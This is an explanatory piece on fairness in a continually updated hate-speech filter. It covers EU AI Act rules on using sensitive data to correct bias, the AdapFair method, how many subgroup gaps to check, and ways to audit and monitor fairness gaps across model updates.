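Article 4a covers "special categories" of personal data. According to the annotated copy of *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. The stricter conditions therefore apply only to the race labels, though ordinary data protection law still applies to the gender labels. This may make the old target, race, harder to check than the new one, gender.

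Article 10(5) allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data for correcting bias. A hate speech filter is probably not high-risk, so the old rule would not have helped the platform. Article 4a extends the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems, but does not oblige those outside the high-risk rules to look for bias. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but lawmakers restored the test of "strict necessity", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

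The platform must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must also secure the labels, limit their reuse, document why it needs them and keep them from other parties. An outside auditor might therefore have to give the platform its calculations to run and receive only the resulting rates.

The hardest condition for continual learning is that the labels must be "deleted once the bias has been corrected", or earlier if their retention period ends. On a narrow reading, the platform would delete its race labels after the race stage and have none left to check the race gap after the gender stage. It could argue that a bias is not corrected as long as later training may bring it back, but Article 4a doesn't settle this. The platform could also collect new race labels for each check and justify the collection each time.

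This condition makes it harder to use methods that rely on old attribute labels, such as FaIRL, FSW and DAM. ModDiffy can add a gender component without race labels, but the platform would still need race labels to test the components together.

Inferring the missing labels, as HateDebias does from profile pictures, introduces errors that can look like changes in the filter. Suppose the true race gap stays at 4 points, the two groups are equally large and 14% of the inferred labels are wrong at random. The measured gap is then 2.9 points. If a better inference tool lowers the error rate to 5%, the measured gap rises to 3.6 and exceeds a tolerance of 3, even though the filter hasn't changed. The platform should use the same tool to label the posts for both measurements, and check that tool against a sample of users who state their own race.

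Ferrara describes estimating fairness without labeled data as very challenging and notes that impossibility theorems limit what such methods can achieve, so working without any labels is not a general solution.

### When the filter learns from its own decisions

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, called "feedback loops" (European Commission, *Article 15*). The July 2026 amendment left this wording unchanged.

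A filter has a feedback loop if it trains on its own decisions. Every harmless post by a Black user that it removes becomes another training example of hate speech, so the next version may flag even more such posts. Having people check a random sample of all posts, including those the filter left up, would help break the loop.

The gender stage can bring the race gap back even if people have labeled every post correctly. This kind of fairness forgetting involves no feedback loop, so the rule on feedback loops does not cover it. Article 15 also requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. It is unclear whether a race gap that returns while accuracy stays the same would count as a disruption.

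Owners of high-risk systems also have a reason to describe likely bias corrections in the first conformity assessment, because doing so makes a later correction less likely to count as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that term includes a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan for in that assessment.

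### AdapFair: changing the input instead of the model

Once it has labels, the platform could use any of the methods described earlier. Huang, Tang and Chang (2024), in *AdapFair*, propose one for owners who can't retrain their model. It leaves the classifier $f$ unchanged and trains a transformation $T$ that alters each input before the classifier receives it. The training minimizes

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, f(T(X)))\big] + (1-\lambda)\, W(R_0, R_1)$$

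The first term keeps the predictions accurate. $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the distributions of the classifier's scores for the two groups, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

For example, suppose two posts by women score 0.3 and 0.7 and two by men score 0.5 and 0.9. Pairing 0.3 with 0.5 and 0.7 with 0.9 gives the smallest average squared difference, so the distance is (0.04 + 0.04)/2 = 0.04. At a threshold of 0.6, the filter flags one post from each group, so there is no parity gap. At 0.8, it flags only a man's post. The distance is 0.04 whatever the threshold, so reducing it makes parity less dependent on which threshold the owner chooses.

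The owner can change the fairness measure by changing which scores the distance compares. Comparing all scores aims at demographic parity. The platform would compare only the scores of harmless posts for its false positive target.

$T$ is a normalizing flow, a neural network whose steps can all be reversed, which helps to preserve useful information in the input. One version trains a separate transformation for each group and requires a person's group label for every decision. Another uses the same transformation for everybody and requires group labels only during training.

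Huang, Tang and Chang tested AdapFair in four settings. The first compared it with other debiasing methods on ordinary tabular data. The second changed the population: it applied a health model trained on men to women, and an income model trained in Michigan to people in Alabama. AdapFair kept the gaps small in both cases with little loss of accuracy. But it could adapt its transformation to the new population, while three of the competing methods were trained only on the old one. The test shows that adaptation helps, but not that AdapFair would beat those methods if they could adapt too.

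In the third test, AdapFair adapted a classifier trained for equalized odds so that it would meet demographic parity. This substantially reduced the classifier's parity gap, which had been about 30 points. The results compare accuracy with the parity gap but leave out equalized odds, so it is unclear whether the classifier still met its original target.

The fourth used DenseNet-201, an image model with about 20 million parameters, to recognize a skin disease. The team corrected for each attribute separately, starting from the same model each time.

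| Attribute | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 17.1 | 4.7 | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Age | 31.0 | 3.5 | 74.9% | 66.0% |
| Sex | 11.7 | 6.2 | 74.9% | 75.9% |

The age correction lowered accuracy by 8.9 points. Demographic parity itself may explain part of this loss, if the disease is more common at some ages than at others. The improvement for sex is no larger than the variation between runs.

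AdapFair needs the classifier's gradients, which show how the score would respond to small changes in the input, even though the paper calls the classifier a black box. A service that returns only scores or decisions does not provide these gradients. The owner also needs correct labels and group labels from the new population. The experiments used tables and images. AdapFair would need further adaptation for a text filter, because $T$ would have to change the numerical representations of words.

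Leaving the classifier unchanged doesn't protect the race correction either, because the classifier now receives different inputs. If the platform trains $T$ for gender alone, the race gap can grow. Adding a distance for race to the loss would counteract this but would require race labels.

### How many gaps to check

Before releasing the new version, the platform has to decide which groups to compare. With four two-valued attributes, as in HateDebias, the number of comparisons depends on how many attributes the platform combines.

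| Attributes combined | Groups | Pairs to compare | Expected false alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Two at a time | 24 | 36 | 1.8 |
| Three at a time | 32 | 112 | 5.6 |
| All four | 16 | 120 | 6.0 |

For example, there are six ways to choose two attributes. Each choice gives four groups, which form six pairs, so there are 36 pairs in total. The last column shows how many pairs would appear to differ by chance if the filter treated everybody equally and the platform tested each pair at the 5% significance level. Checking all the pairs takes 272 comparisons and gives 13.6 false alarms on average. Testing separately for false positives and missed hate doubles both numbers, and the platform has to repeat the tests after every update.

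The platform can make the tests stricter, but it will miss more real gaps, especially since estimates for small groups are already less precise. A reasonable compromise is to choose a few important combinations in advance and treat unexpected gaps elsewhere as reasons to collect more data.

### Comparing the old and new versions

The platform can measure what the update changed by running both versions on the same new posts. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, study this design, with posts or other cases that played no part in training or in any decision about the updates. Let $g_{\text{new},t}$ and $g_{\text{old},t}$ be the two versions' signed gaps in period $t$. The average change over $T$ periods is

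$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(|g_{\text{new},t}| - |g_{\text{old},t}|\big)$$

A negative value means the gap shrank. Random errors can bias the estimate by making small gaps look larger than they are. If the true gap is zero, one sample may give +2 points and another −2, but both have an absolute value of 2.

In one example, the old model has no gap and the new one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other, the old model's gap appears to be about 2 points on average, so the estimated increase is 3.05 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten such periods makes the estimate more stable but leaves it at about 3 points.

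How uncertainty is calculated also matters. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits to compare two kinds of 95% interval, both based on repeated samples drawn from the audit data. The percentile interval takes the middle 95% of the results, while the basic interval mirrors that range around the original estimate. Each audit compared true positive rates and produced a verdict only if the interval was enough to determine whether the gap had shrunk by more than 0.5 points, grown by more than 0.5 points, or stayed within that margin.

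| Interval | Contained the true change | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

The basic interval gave about five times as many verdicts, but 10% of them were wrong, compared with 4% for the percentile interval. Thirteen of the wrong verdicts were false findings of a reduction. The two intervals were equally wide and used the same data, so an owner couldn't have told from their width which was more reliable. The platform should therefore choose its method and margin before it sees the results. Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting each group's own rates, which would reveal levelling down.

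Suppose the platform tests 10,000 harmless posts from each group. The gender gap falls from 5 points to 2, and the race gap rises from 2 to 2.5. With false positive rates near 8%, each gap has a margin of error of about 0.75 points. The gender gap meets its tolerance of 3 points, but the race gap could be as high as 3.25. The platform should collect more race labels or improve the correction before it releases the update.

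### Certifying a range of updates

An outside audit can take months, and the platform may want to update the filter in the meantime. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask which updates would leave the audited gap the same. The auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of the models the owner might switch to. In a weak audit, the auditor finds one of these models whose demographic parity gap is as close as possible to the current model's. In a strong audit, the auditor finds all of these models whose gap is nearly the same as the current model's.

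By their main theorem, the number of samples needed for a weak audit grows with the variety of ways the permitted models can treat the groups, which they call the SP dimension. It also grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples. If one group makes up 10% of the sample instead of half, the sufficient number is about 2.8 times as high. A weak audit is possible only if the SP dimension is finite.

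The SP dimension reflects only the differences between models that affect how the groups compare. For three people, two from one group and one from the other, there are eight ways to accept or reject them, but Ajarra and Basu count only five distinct patterns of group treatment. Auditing parity can therefore require less information than learning everything about the model.

The auditor has to assume that the owner has described the permitted updates correctly and will stay within them. The sample must also represent future users, because the same model can have a different gap in a new population. The theorem covers demographic parity, so it provides no guarantee for the platform's false positive target.

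Keeping a gap the same is also a weaker goal than keeping a model fair. The parity measure ignores direction, so an update that turns a 3-point disadvantage for women into a 3-point disadvantage for men would pass. In tests with 1,000 samples, the estimated parity gap was off by 0.8 points on student data and 2.3 points on a reoffending dataset, and the latter error is too large to check a 3-point tolerance reliably.

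### Monitoring after release

A fairness gap can still grow after the platform has checked and released the new version, and the cause is not always accidental. Luo and Shu (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias* that deliberately planted unfairness can survive later updates.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) describes monitors that update an estimate and its margin of error after every decision. A pointwise monitor has, for example, a 95% chance of being right at any given moment, but if the platform checks continually, the monitor will almost certainly be wrong at some point. A uniform monitor has a 95% chance of never being wrong, but needs a wider margin. For a constant rate, the paper's formulas give the following margins.

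| Harmless posts observed | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.4 points | ±1.0 point |

These margins apply to one group's false positive rate. The margin for the gap between two groups is the sum of their margins, so the uniform margin is about 2 points even with 100,000 harmless posts per group. Such large samples are expensive because people have to confirm that the posts are harmless.

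No monitor can predict a system's long-run fairness without some assumption about how the system changes, because the system could behave one way for any length of time and then switch. Cano and colleagues describe monitors for several kinds of gradual change, but each requires knowing how the change works. An alarm setting that works for one sample may also fail for another. In simulations by Roy and colleagues, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the sample of patients than on the disease.

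The platform should restart its monitor after every update. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 5% of 100,000 harmless posts by Black users, and an update then raises the rate to 8%. Without a restart, after another 10,000 harmless posts the monitor would report a running average of only 5.3%, with a margin of about 1 point that excludes the true rate of 8%.
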